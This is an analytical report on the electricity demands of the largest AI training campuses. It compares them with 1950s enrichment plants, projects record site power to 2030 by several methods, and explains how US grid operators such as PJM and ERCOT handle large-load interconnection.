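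The most important difference for the grid is how steadily the sites draw power. If a 1 GW campus ran a single job that fluctuated like the 50,000-GPU example described earlier, and nothing smoothed the load, its draw would swing by 800 MW every few seconds. Smelters and enrichment plants have no such cycle. Paducah's draw did vary between 900 and 1,750 MW, but over the two years 2011 and 2012 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2013). The older sites are good evidence that a grid can deliver gigawatts to one customer, but not that it can cope with rapid 800 MW swings.

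AI training is easier to interrupt than smelting. A training run can resume from its last saved state, while a smelter that loses power for several hours may need months to restart all its cells. Uranium enrichment was probably in between. The uranium gas turns solid at room temperature, so the whole system had to stay warm. But workers later rebuilt the Portsmouth plant in small sections, taking up to four out of service at a time, according to the Department of Energy.

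The way the government paid for its power also made large investments less risky. Congress gave TVA the money for Kingston, which cost $198 million. OVEC invested about $385 million in its plants and lines, but it had a 25-year contract with the government. The AEC preferred the Ohio Valley partly because local industry could absorb the surplus if the government no longer needed the power, which would keep cancellation costs low. A utility that builds for an AI company also risks its customer no longer needing the power, and an AI company's long-term demand is less certain than the government's was.

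AI developers can afford to pay more for power, however. Epoch AI expected that by 2030 the infrastructure to power the GPUs in a training run would cost around 40% as much as the GPUs. Enrichment plants needed cheap electricity, but an AI developer with billions of dollars' worth of chips waiting for power may gain more from an early connection than from a low price.

### Why the record stops near 3 GW

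Paducah's 3 GW, the highest figure among these sites, would support 2.1 to 2.5 GW of IT power, depending on the PUE. No enrichment plant or smelter is known to have drawn 5 GW. The five power stations built for the three enrichment plants had a combined capacity of 6.6 GW, but the plants were at least 150 miles apart. OpenAI (2026) has agreed to take about 8 GW of IT power at the former Portsmouth site, more than four times the power in the AEC's contract for the enrichment plant there.

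The AEC spread its plants out because it feared a Soviet attack, and its rules required the 150-mile distance. The absence of a larger load therefore does not show that one was impossible. If the AEC had put all its new capacity in one place, the largest historical load might be much higher. A campus of 5 to 10 GW is untested, and the 1950s offer little evidence about whether a grid could supply it.

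The AEC also had advantages that a private developer lacks. It could take land by condemnation, and it got permission to occupy the Army's site at Paducah within about a month of choosing it. Its power suppliers did not have to wait in a modern interconnection queue, and the main federal laws on environmental review and air pollution did not exist until around 1970. But local opposition in Louisville and a dispute with unions in Cincinnati led the AEC to build its third plant at Portsmouth, its third choice.

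Even with all this support, the AEC's suppliers needed 30 to 37 months to start their first new generators. Some AI campuses have reached first power much sooner by using existing grid capacity or turbines they could install quickly. The AEC's schedule is an optimistic guide for a campus that needs several gigawatts from new power plants and transmission lines.

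## Projecting the largest site to 2030

At the end of November 2026, Colossus 2 held the record with about 1.25 GW of IT power. Four ways of projecting the record to the end of 2030, 49 months later, give results from 1 GW to more than 30 GW.

| Method | Main input | Result for 2030 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in the record | Doubling every 10 months since mid-2024 | About 30 GW of IT power | Ignores physical and financial limits |
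| Known construction | A site due to reach 2.3 GW in 2028 | 3–8 GW of IT power | Sites for 2029 and 2030 may not be visible yet |
| Demand | Growth in training computation | 4–16 GW of facility power | Does not ask whether anyone can supply the power |
| Local supply | Power plants and data-center growth as of 2024 | 1–5 GW of facility power | Predates plans for multi-gigawatt off-grid campuses |

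### Extending the trend

The *doubling time* of a quantity is the time it takes to become twice as large. If the record grows at a constant rate from P₀ to P₁ in t months, its doubling time is

T = t × ln 2 / ln(P₁ / P₀)

and after s more months at the same rate it will stand at P₁ × 2^(s/T).

In September 2026, Epoch AI listed the six times since mid-2024 that a site had set a new record for IT power, from 237 MW at Google's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, in August 2024 to 946 MW at Colossus 2 in June 2026. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these figures implies that record power grew 2.3-fold a year, doubling every 10 months (90% confidence interval 8 to 13 months).

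Starting from a round 1 GW in late November 2026, the trend leads to

1 GW × 2^(49/10) ≈ 30 GW

by the end of 2030. Starting from Colossus 2's 1.25 GW gives 37 GW. The two records set since September, by New Carlisle in October and Colossus 2 in November, were 10–20% below the trend line. Including them in the fit lengthens the doubling time to about 11 months and lowers the result to around 28 GW.

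The statistical uncertainty is much larger than these differences. At the ends of Epoch AI's confidence interval, 1.9 and 2.7 times a year, 1 GW would grow to 14 GW and 58 GW. Epoch AI also refitted the line 10,000 times with random errors in the dates and power figures, and got growth rates from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year. The lowest would give only 5 GW. In two of the six original records, New Carlisle broke its own earlier record, so the line rests on fewer than six independent data points.

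A campus with 30 GW of IT power would need 36 to 42 GW of facility power. According to Epoch AI, peak demand is about 31 GW in New York State and 19 GW in the Netherlands. The world's AI data centers had a combined capacity of roughly 30 GW at the end of 2025. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports on an International Energy Agency study and gives a projected capacity of around 50 GW for 93 large "AI factories", an average of just over 0.5 GW each.

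The construction rate is just as implausible. To reach 30 GW, Colossus 2 would have to add an average of almost 590 MW a month for four years, about eight times its average since it was first powered. It would have to add 15 GW in the final ten months.

Under this trend, the largest site's power would also grow faster than the industry's. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, the power needed for new chips grows only 1.8 times a year. The largest site's power can grow 2.3 times a year for a while, but only if a single campus takes a growing share of the world's chips. By the end of 2030, that share would be almost three times today's.

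The trend can still be useful for the near future. It put the record for late November 2026 at about 1.4 GW, fairly close to the actual figure. Epoch AI extended the line only to May 2028, so that the projection would cover about as much time as the data.

### Following the sites under construction

Epoch AI's dataset includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. Epoch AI expects the largest of these to be Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. The next largest would be New Carlisle, with 1,925 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico, with 1,750 MW, both in 2028. Fairwater Wisconsin would need 2.7 to 3.2 GW of facility power, about as much as the Paducah enrichment plant.

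The sites due in 2028 have about half the power expected from the trend for their dates. When Epoch AI fitted a line with a bend to the past and projected records together, power after the bend grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, doubling about every 20 months. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown because the part of the line after the bend is based on five projections.

A similar figure follows directly from the formula above. Colossus 2 had 1,246 MW at the end of November 2026, and Fairwater Wisconsin should have 2,263 MW about 17.4 months later:

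T = 17.4 × ln 2 / ln(2,263 / 1,246) ≈ 20 months

Another 31.6 months at that rate, from mid-May 2028 to the end of 2030, would bring the record to 6.7 GW. But the result changes considerably with the choice of dates:

| First point | Second point | Doubling time | Record at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,037 MW, October 2026 | 2,263 MW, May 2028 | 17 months | 8.4 GW |
| 946 MW, June 2026 | 2,263 MW, May 2028 | 18 months | 7.5 GW |
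| 1,246 MW, November 2026 | 2,263 MW, May 2028 | 20 months | 6.7 GW |
| 1,246 MW, November 2026 | 1,925 MW, March 2028 | 25 months | 4.9 GW |
| 1,246 MW, November 2026 | 2,263 MW, six months late | 27 months | 4.3 GW |
| 1,246 MW, November 2026 | 2,263 MW, one year late | 34 months | 3.4 GW |

The late cases are not especially pessimistic. At the three campuses that reached 1 GW of facility power in 2026, the remaining work took 1.4 to 2.2 times as long as Epoch AI had forecast. The same overrun would make Fairwater Wisconsin 7 to 21 months late. But the latest 300 MW at Colossus 2 came earlier than Epoch AI expected, and another company could overtake Microsoft.

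A bigger problem is that the largest site in 2030 may not be in the data. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. A campus that opens in 2030 could therefore still be empty land in 2028, and any list of known sites will include fewer that open late in the decade, whether or not growth is slowing.

However, a late start would make a record much harder to set. Colossus 2 has added an average of 59 MW a month since construction began. At that pace, a campus that broke ground in January 2029 would have only 1.4 GW by the end of 2030. A campus started in January 2027 would have to add an average of 104 MW a month to reach 5 GW by then. Any site that sets a record far above 2 or 3 GW is probably already under construction or will be soon.

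Assuming that a site adds the same capacity each month gives lower figures than assuming compound growth. If Colossus 2 kept adding the 75 MW a month it has averaged since it first had power, it would have about 4.9 GW at the end of 2030. At the 39 to 55 MW a month typical of the other large campuses, it would have 3.2 to 3.9 GW. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to stop at 1,531 MW in 2027, so even these figures assume an expansion that isn't in Epoch's data.

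The record for computing capacity at one site may stay closer to its past growth trend than the record for power. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing record had doubled every seven months, and expected it to return to that trend in late 2027 or early 2028 after a pause. That is growth of 3.3 times a year, compared with 2.3 times for power, and a 40% annual improvement in chip efficiency would account for about that difference. One site could therefore still hold a much larger computer even if growth in power slows.

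### What the largest training run would need

The demand forecast comes from EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for EPRI, a nonprofit energy research institute. It projects the power needed for the largest training run, on the reasoning that a developer needs more power if it uses more computation, and less if its hardware is more efficient or it lets the run last longer:

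growth in power = growth in computation / (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

In the past, computation has grown roughly 4 times a year, efficiency 1.4 times and duration 1.26 times. With these rates, the formula gives power growth of about 2.3 times a year, close to the 2.2 times that Epoch AI measured from the hardware used in frontier runs. The forecast to 2030 uses slightly different rates.

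| Factor | Past annual growth | Assumed annual growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 4.2 times since 2018 | 4.2 times, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Hardware energy efficiency | 26–40% | 33–52% |
| Length of the run | 26–50% | 10–20% |

The figure for computation extrapolates the trend. EPRI argues that investment was still growing fast and that larger runs still produced better models, but it expects growth of 4 times a year to slow, "almost certainly by the 2030s".

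The lower figure for efficiency averages two trends, 26% a year for a broad set of GPUs and 40% a year for the leading AI chips. The higher figure adds a one-time doubling, spread over five years, from a switch to 8-bit numbers in training. Most models at the time used 16-bit numbers.

The forecast departs most from past trends in how long training runs last. Many runs already lasted around 100 days, and growth of 15% a year would take them to 200 days by 2030. Developers have good reason not to go much further, because hardware and algorithms improve so quickly that a run lasting more than about 15 months would produce a worse model than one that started later and finished at the same time. Competition between companies favors even shorter runs. If run length grows more slowly, developers need more chips at once to do the same amount of training, so power demand grows faster.

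Random draws from these ranges gave power growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, with an 80% range of 2.2 to 2.9. At those rates, power doubles about every 8 to 10.5 months, much the same as in the site record. EPRI concluded that the largest training run would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

The forecast of 4 to 16 GW by 2030 seems to refer to the start of that year. The trend line for the largest runs stood at about 80 MW at the start of 2025, and five years of growth at 2.2 and 2.9 times a year give 4.1 and 16.4 GW. Another year at the same rates would give 9 to 48 GW, so the forecast is a poor guide to what is achievable by the end of 2030. The forecast is equivalent to roughly 3 to 13 GW of IT power.

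EPRI did not model the supply of power. It says that obtaining more than a few gigawatts at one site may be extremely difficult, and that 10 GW training runs may not be feasible by 2030 even if they are spread across several sites. Epoch AI repeats the warning in its summary, especially for the upper end of the range. The forecast therefore describes how much power developers would want if computation kept growing at its past rate, not how much the largest campus will have.

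Cost could also be an obstacle. EPRI estimates that $371 billion would pay for about 10 GW of AI capacity. At that price, 16 GW would cost almost $600 billion, for hardware that one company would use for a single run.

The three growth rates also affect one another. A developer that reaches the limit on how long a run can last may accept a smaller run instead of buying a larger cluster, and more efficient chips may lead it to do more computation instead of using less power. EPRI acknowledges both problems and offers the historical growth rate of 2.2 times a year as a more cautious baseline.

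Training computation may have fallen behind its trend. EPRI estimates that training xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At growth of 4.2 times a year, the largest run would have reached around 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by July 2026, but Ostrovsky gave a figure that month of around 10<sup>26</sup> for a recent run. Both estimates are rough and companies disclose little, so this is weak evidence at most.

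Campuses have grown well beyond what the largest training run in the forecast would need. The forecast's growth rates imply that this run would draw about 0.4 to 0.6 GW in late 2026, while Colossus 2 needs up to 1.74 GW. Several companies share that campus, and they also use it to serve customers and run experiments. Running one very large training job is therefore only part of the reason for building such large sites. By 2028, a single run would need all of Fairwater Wisconsin at the forecast's fastest growth rate and less than half of it at the slowest.

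*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives another projection for a single system, based on more than 500 AI computing clusters built since 2019. The power requirement of the leading cluster had doubled every year, and Epoch AI extended this trend to 9 GW in 2030. Doubling Colossus 1's 278 MW in February 2025 five times gives 8.9 GW. This method uses direct data on clusters and needs no assumptions about how long runs last, but it too leaves out supply. Power doubles every 12 months in this projection instead of every 10, so it grows about 17-fold over the 49 months to the end of 2030 instead of about 30-fold.

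### The 2024 estimate from local power supply

In 2024, Epoch AI looked at the supply side and concluded that campuses of 1 to 5 GW were likely possible by 2030. It estimated that they would allow training runs of 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP.

Epoch AI first considered putting a campus next to a power plant. At least 27 US plants had a capacity above 2.5 GW, and the largest, the Grand Coulee dam in Washington State, had 6.8 GW. But long-term contracts probably committed much of their output to other customers. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and two utilities were trying to limit it to 300 MW because they thought Amazon would avoid its share of grid costs. New plants looked too slow to build. The most recent US power stations above 3 GW had taken around five years, and Epoch AI thought it unlikely that any already planned could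 support a campus of more than 3 GW by 2030, so a larger campus would have to draw on the grid.

Epoch AI estimated what a local grid could deliver by looking at Northern Virginia, the largest data-center market in the country. Nearly 300 data centers there had a combined peak capacity of 5 GW. The main utility, Dominion, expected their load to grow about 10% a year, quadrupling in 15 years. At that rate, it would reach around 10 GW by 2030. A single campus was unlikely to need more power than a whole region of data centers, so Epoch AI considered 10 GW an approximate ceiling.

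The upper figure of 5 GW came from industry statements. The head of NextEra, a large US utility, had said that a 5 GW site would be hard to find but that 1 GW sites existed. The press had also reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering a campus called Stargate that might reach 5 GW by 2030.

The same report estimated how much power a training run would need in 2030 if compute kept growing on trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a frontier model of the time, was trained on 16,000 H100 chips, which drew 27 MW in total, or about 1,700 watts each, including cooling. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of 4, the use of 8-bit numbers by a factor of 2, and longer runs by a factor of 3. Together these would cut it by a factor of 24, so power would grow only about 200-fold, to around 6 GW. Epoch AI thought this was slightly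 more than one campus could get, and expected the largest runs to be spread over several sites.

Much of this reasoning is now out of date. Colossus 2 passed the lower end of the range in 2026. A group of sites has replaced the planned single 5 GW Stargate campus, and Epoch AI expects their combined power to exceed 9 GW by 2029. Northern Virginia also looks likely to grow faster than Dominion's old forecast, although new data centers there face long waits for power.

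The assumption about power plants has changed most. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that the largest campuses proposed in 2025 were multi-gigawatt sites whose developers intended to build and run their own off-grid supply. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) found the same for the largest proposals in the first half of 2026. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers. Under these plans, a campus above 3 GW would no longer have to rely on the grid. But none of these proposals shows that a developer can complete several gigawatts of its own generation at one site by 2030.

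### Is electricity the real limit?

The four projections differ partly because forecasters disagree about how severely electricity supply limits AI. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that getting power will add months, not years, to construction times. It assumes that US AI data centers will need 100 GW by 2030, a deliberately high figure, and adds up the possible sources of that power.

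GE Vernova and Siemens alone plan to produce more than 200 GW of gas turbines by 2030, though many of these will go to other industries and countries. Solar installations at the 2024 rate would add 200 GW of capacity in five years, which Epoch AI estimates could power 40 GW of data centers. Data centers that cut their power use during peak demand could use tens of gigawatts of existing grid capacity. The chips in a frontier data center cost about ten times as much as the power, so even if power prices tripled, electricity would still cost much less than the chips.

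*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, takes the opposite view, calling electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. Its data run to January 2025, when US power plants had a rated capacity of 1,318 GW, 172 GW more than in 2010. But much of the growth was in wind and solar, which planners can't fully count on at peak demand. The grid operator PJM counts 1 GW of coal as 840 MW of dependable capacity, 1 GW of onshore wind as 340 MW and 1 GW of solar as 130 MW. Adjusted this way, US capacity stagnated or perhaps even fell between 2010 and 2025.

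CSIS concludes that the United States has effectively no spare capacity and that each new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of dependable generation in the same region. It reports waits of up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia and says the big cloud companies already owned chips they could not power.

Epoch AI and CSIS often agree on the facts. Epoch AI says the grid has plenty of spare power most of the time, while CSIS is concerned with the hours of highest demand. Both cite xAI's rented gas generators in Memphis. CSIS sees them as a sign of how scarce power had become, since xAI was willing to pay far more than the normal price to avoid waiting for the grid. Epoch AI sees them as proof that a determined developer can get around the shortage.

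Their disagreement about turbines matters more for 2030. Epoch AI considers how many turbines factories can make, while CSIS considers who has already bought them. CSIS expected a gas plant ordered in early 2025 to start no earlier than 2030 because order books were full past 2028. Epoch AI suggests that AI companies could buy other customers' places in the queue. It gives 36 to 48 months from order to operation for large, efficient plants and 18 to 24 months for smaller turbines. On that schedule, a large plant ordered in December 2026 would start producing power between December 2029 and December 2030, and small turbines would start in the second half of 2028. Even on Epoch AI's figures, a multi-gigawatt campus that starts now and relies on large new plants has almost no margin for delay.

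Experience in 2026 mostly supports Epoch AI's view for campuses of around 1 GW. Colossus 2 grew quickly on its own turbines, and Meta waited about three months for the gas plant for its first finished tents in Ohio. But this evidence comes from projects that got power. A developer facing a seven-year wait would probably go elsewhere, and its project would not be among the campuses measured. In November 2026, Morales still described grids, not chips, as the real bottleneck.

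Epoch AI's case is weaker for a single site of 5 GW or more. It concedes that a national power surplus is not enough if a training run needs all its power in one place, but offers two responses. First, OpenAI and Oracle found several sites for gigawatt-scale campuses within about a year. This shows that 1 GW sites are available, but is little evidence that much larger ones are. Second, developers could split a run between locations. This may well keep AI training on trend, but it would also remove much of the reason to build a record-breaking campus. Even if Epoch AI is right that electricity won't seriously slow AI, the largest single site could still stay far below 10 GW.

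## Getting a grid connection: from request to energized site

Most large campuses need the grid for at least part of their power, and a utility will not connect a campus until engineers have checked that the network can supply it. For a load of 1 GW or more, the studies, contracts and construction usually take years. A developer that wants 2 GW of IT power from the grid by the end of 2030 must apply by about the end of January 2027, even if the process is fast.

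### Who decides what

The *utility* owns the local lines and substations. It receives the developer's request, designs the connection and builds most of the new equipment. In much of the country, a *regional grid operator* runs the high-voltage network that connects many utilities and plans its expansion. The largest is PJM, which serves 67 million people in an area stretching from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. ERCOT runs the grid that supplies about 90% of Texas's electricity.

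*State utility commissions* regulate what utilities charge their customers and usually approve the routes of major new lines. The *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity and interstate transmission, so PJM needs FERC's approval to change its rules. ERCOT's grid is almost entirely outside FERC's authority, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas approves ERCOT's rules.

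PJM has limited control over new data centers. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) explains that developers apply to the local utility, which follows its own study process, while PJM studies the effects on the wider grid. If the utility plans local upgrades for the new load, PJM only tests whether they would harm reliability elsewhere. PJM's rules contain no study procedure specifically for large loads. RTO Insider reports that FERC denied a complaint by PJM's independent market monitor about PJM's authority to reject such loads, saying it was considering the issues in other cases.

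### A 1 GW request, step by step

The developer starts with an *application* that gives the location of the campus and the power it will need each year, usually with proof that the developer controls the land. It also pays a deposit toward the studies. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, charges a $10,000 application fee and a $100,000 study deposit, plus up to $225,000 for two further studies. The total is at most $335,000, less than a hundred-thousandth of the cost of a 1 GW campus, based on EPRI's estimate of $371 billion for 10 GW. These deposits are small for anyone who could plausibly finance such a project, though FERC expected them to discourage speculative requests.

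The next step is the *load study*. Engineers add the campus to a computer model of the grid, usually at the hour of highest demand, and calculate the power flow on every line. They repeat the calculation with a line or power plant out of service, because the grid has to keep working through such failures. They look for overloaded equipment, low voltage and instability.

An AI campus may need an extra study of events that last fractions of a second. SPP also limits how fast a large load may change its draw, normally to 20 MW a minute. At that rate, a 1 GW campus would take 50 minutes to go from zero to full power. A training job whose draw swung by 800 MW every few seconds would break the limit unless the operator smoothed the swings with batteries or other equipment.

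The *facilities study* sets out the design of the substations, transformers and lines needed to fix the problems found so far, with a cost and a completion date. Developers can withdraw if they don't like the result. Power plants go through a similar process. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) reports that almost 40% of power plant withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at the stage equivalent to the load study.

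If the developer goes ahead, it signs an *agreement* with the utility. The agreement sets the amount of power, the delivery schedule, who pays for the upgrades and what the developer owes if it uses less power than planned. The utility then builds the *upgrades* and *energizes* the site in stages as the substations and buildings are ready.

PJM has proposed a joint process for loads and power plants that would take about 12 months (Bielak 2026, *Show Cause for Large Loads Framework*). In the first three months, PJM would run three to five rounds of quick studies. After each round, developers would have to post a larger share of the estimated upgrade costs as security, which they could lose, until they had posted 100%. Full studies would take another eight months, and finalizing the agreements would take one more. The security requirement should filter out weak projects much more effectively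 than SPP's deposits.

| Step | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Application and screening | Utility, then regional operator | 3 months in PJM's proposal |
| Load and facilities studies | Utility for the local connection, regional operator for the wider grid | 8 months in PJM's proposal |
| Agreement | Utility and developer, under state rules for retail service and FERC rules for transmission | 1 month in PJM's proposal |
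| Upgrades | Utility builds them; state commission approves major lines | Roughly 21 months for power plants, more where long new lines are necessary |
| Staged energization | Utility, in coordination with regional operator | 14 months at Abilene and 16 at New Carlisle, from first power to 0.8–1.0 GW of IT power |

PJM's timetable may be too optimistic for a campus because it covers only the service PJM provides over the wider network. Bielak notes that utilities would keep their existing process for connecting large loads. If a utility finishes its study late, the 12 months will not be enough.

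### Two queues

In news reports, "the interconnection queue" can mean either the list of power plants waiting for permission to feed electricity into the grid or the list of large loads waiting for permission to draw it. A campus with its own power plant may have a request in both.

The best-known statistics on grid connection times are for power plants. In 2005 the median plant waited less than 20 months for a connection, according to Works in Progress. By 2023 the wait was 55 months. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to agreement was 34.2 months. Subtracting this from the 55-month wait suggests that roughly 21 months passed between agreement and operation, though the two figures cover different groups of projects.

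The 55 months does not apply to a data center. Waits for large loads depend heavily on the utility and on nearby spare capacity. CSIS found waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, which is at the high end. At New Carlisle, Amazon had 398 MW of IT power running 16 months after construction began, presumably on grid power, though it must have applied for the connection earlier.

| Queue | Date | Size |
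|---|---|---|
| PJM, power plants | August 2026 | 201.5 GW in 715 projects |
| ERCOT, power plants | January 2025 | 384 GW, mostly solar and batteries |
| ERCOT, data centers only | October 2025 | 143.5 GW |
| ERCOT, all large loads | June 2026 | 438 GW, almost 90% of it data centers |

The PJM figure comes from POWER Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*. ERCOT's power-plant total is the sum of figures from CSIS. The October figure for Texas data centers is from Works in Progress, and the June total is from Walton (2026), *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*. There is no equivalent figure for loads in PJM, which proposed a central registry of large loads only in August 2026.

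ERCOT's large-load queue is about five times its grid's record demand, so most of it cannot become working data centers by 2030. Developers may request connections before they have customers, or request connections in several places for the same project.

### A place in the queue is not power

Even serious projects often drop out of the queue for a grid connection. Works in Progress reports that developers have withdrawn 72% of the power plant connection requests submitted since 2000. Because the figure doesn't cover data centers, it gives only a rough idea of how many of them will drop out.

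Withdrawals also affect the projects that remain. Engineers normally assume that projects earlier in the queue will go ahead and pay for their upgrades. If one withdraws, they may have to repeat the studies for those behind it. In one extreme case, a 242 MW wind farm was already operating when a new study raised its upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million. Grid operators now often study projects in groups, so that a single withdrawal matters less.

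A project can still be delayed or abandoned after its grid connection is approved. PJM has signed connection agreements for 51 GW of power plants, but it told POWER Magazine that many of them "are either not being built at all" or face delays from state permits and supply chains. A data center with an agreement for 1 GW may get only 200 MW at first, with the rest phased in over several years.

A pending grid request also doesn't show that a campus is idle. Colossus 1 started up on gas turbines in 2024, when it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid.

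### Planning the power plants

A connection gives a campus access to the grid, but the region also needs enough generation to supply it. Utilities that own power plants usually prepare an *integrated resource plan*, which sets out how they will meet demand over the next 15 years or so. They submit it to the state commission for review every few years. The utility forecasts demand, subtracts the plants it expects to close from its current capacity, and works out what to build or buy.

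According to CSIS, Dominion's 2024 plan, which runs to 2039, includes 6 GW of new gas plants, 12 GW of solar, 4.5 GW of storage and 6 GW of offshore wind. At PJM's ratings of 78% for gas and 13% for solar, the planned gas and solar would provide only about 6 GW at peak demand. CSIS expects the region to host 20 GW or more of data centers by 2030. Dominion can also use its wind farms and storage and buy power from elsewhere in PJM, but its plan alone is far too slow to supply that much new load.

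According to CSIS, utilities generally use new capacity to replace retiring plants before they allocate it to new customers. Keeping old coal plants open longer therefore makes more power available to data centers in the next few years, although utilities will eventually have to replace those plants.

The *load forecast* determines how much of this planning takes place. PJM expects peak demand to rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of that. A January 2026 update lowered the 2030 forecast by only 875 MW. Forecasts for individual utilities can change much faster. FERC cites ComEd, Chicago's utility, which in one year added 6 GW to the increase it expects by 2040, bringing it to 11 GW.

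A utility that leaves a real campus out of its forecast may not have enough generation when the campus is ready. If it includes too many campuses that are never built, other customers may have to pay for unused power plants. ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026) reports that ERCOT's forecasts imply a more than fourfold increase in the state's energy production within six years, but that ERCOT itself says they are wrong because of the flood of data-center requests.

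PJM also holds a *capacity auction*, in which power plants and other suppliers commit to be available during a future year that begins in June. The auction sets a price per megawatt per day, which the companies that sell electricity to customers pay on their behalf. For 2027/28, PJM bought 6,623 MW less than it needed to meet its reliability standard. For 2028/29, it was 6,831 MW short, even though the price reached the maximum that FERC allowed, $325 per megawatt-day.

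Such a shortfall means that PJM has less reserve than it considers safe for the hours of highest demand or unexpected plant failures, not that it will have blackouts every day. A campus with 2 GW of IT power would make the problem considerably worse, because it would need 2.4 to 2.8 GW from the grid, or 35–41% of the latest shortfall.

The timing of the auctions makes it hard to bring in new plants. PJM held the latest one in June and July 2026, less than two years before the start of the year it covered. A large gas plant takes 36 to 48 months from order to operation, according to Epoch AI, so the auction comes too late for a new one. Owners can still respond by keeping old plants open or finishing projects already under way.

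In July, PJM therefore proposed a separate purchase of new capacity, with contracts of up to 15 years and an average price of up to $555 per megawatt-day. At that price, capacity for a 1 GW load would cost around $200 million a year, which is a large sum for most customers but small for the owner of a $37 billion campus.

### Texas: from single studies to batches

In 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which required regulators to write connection standards for loads of 75 MW or more, including financial and disclosure requirements, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). The law aimed to improve planning and reduce the risk that utilities would build infrastructure for customers who never connected.

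Until July 2026, ERCOT studied each large load separately. On 11 July, it replaced these individual studies with a group study called Batch Zero (ERCOT, *Implementation of the Batch Zero Process (PGRR145/NPRR1325)*, 2026). To enter, projects must show that they are sufficiently advanced and financially committed. CenterPoint, the utility for Houston, expected about 14 GW of its requests to qualify (Walton, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*, 2026).

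A project that enters the batch is not guaranteed power. ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) divides projects into "base load", which effectively keep the capacity they received in earlier studies, and "studied load", which have none yet. ERCOT will allocate capacity to the studied projects according to what the whole grid can reliably supply. LLI Radar's *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process*, an unofficial tracker based on ERCOT board papers, gives 9 April 2027 as the date for the final allocations. An allocation becomes firm only once the developer has signed an agreement and made the required financial commitments.

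On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the state commission and ERCOT to audit all data centers before approving their connections. *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections* (Soos, 2026) reports that ERCOT then said it would miss its 7 August deadline for classifying the loads in Batch Zero. The commission excused it from the deadline on 20 August.

The Texas audit covers up to 300 projects, most of them data centers (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). The research firm BNEF warned that it could delay 49.8 GW of data-center load and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). As of August 2026, ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

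State environmental regulators had resumed reviewing data-center permits by mid-November, according to *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026). But an environmental permit does not allow a campus to draw power from the grid. The April 2027 allocation date was set before the audit, so it may slip.

### How PJM compares

PJM needs both a more consistent way to study large loads and more generation to serve them. Its new process for power plants should complete studies in one to two years. FERC has also approved a temporary fast track, which Troutman Energy Report's *PJM Proposes Expedited Generator Interconnection Track* (2026) describes as open to up to 10 requests a year. Many approved plants still face permitting and supply problems, so faster studies alone will not provide enough generation by 2030.

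In August 2026, PJM also asked FERC to let large loads connect without enough new generation to cover them, provided PJM could cut their power first in a shortage. FERC rejected most of the plan in October, finding that the curtailment rules intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

| | ERCOT | PJM |
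|---|---|---|
| Size of a "large load" | 75 MW or more | 50 MW or more, as proposed |
| Study process | One batch for qualifying loads | Separate utility processes; joint one-year review proposed |
| How the region pays for enough generation | Mainly through high prices when power is scarce | Capacity auctions as well as energy prices |
| Main regulator of the grid operator | State commission | FERC |
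| Next obstacle | Audit and Batch Zero allocations | FERC approval and a shortage of generation |

ERCOT normally lets power plants in Texas start before every grid upgrade is complete, provided they reduce output when lines are full. Works in Progress credits this for much of ERCOT's speed in connecting them. But ERCOT also forecasts that it will not have enough power to meet demand in summer 2028, so a developer that moves from PJM to Texas would still face a shortage of generation. The audit also shows that Texas can change the rules quickly, even for projects that are well advanced.

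### The federal rulemaking

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider standard procedures for connecting large loads to the interstate grid. His directive included an *advance notice of proposed rulemaking*, which invites comments before an agency writes a rule. The notice also proposed studying loads and power plants together, since a large load and a new plant may need fewer grid upgrades if they are next to each other.

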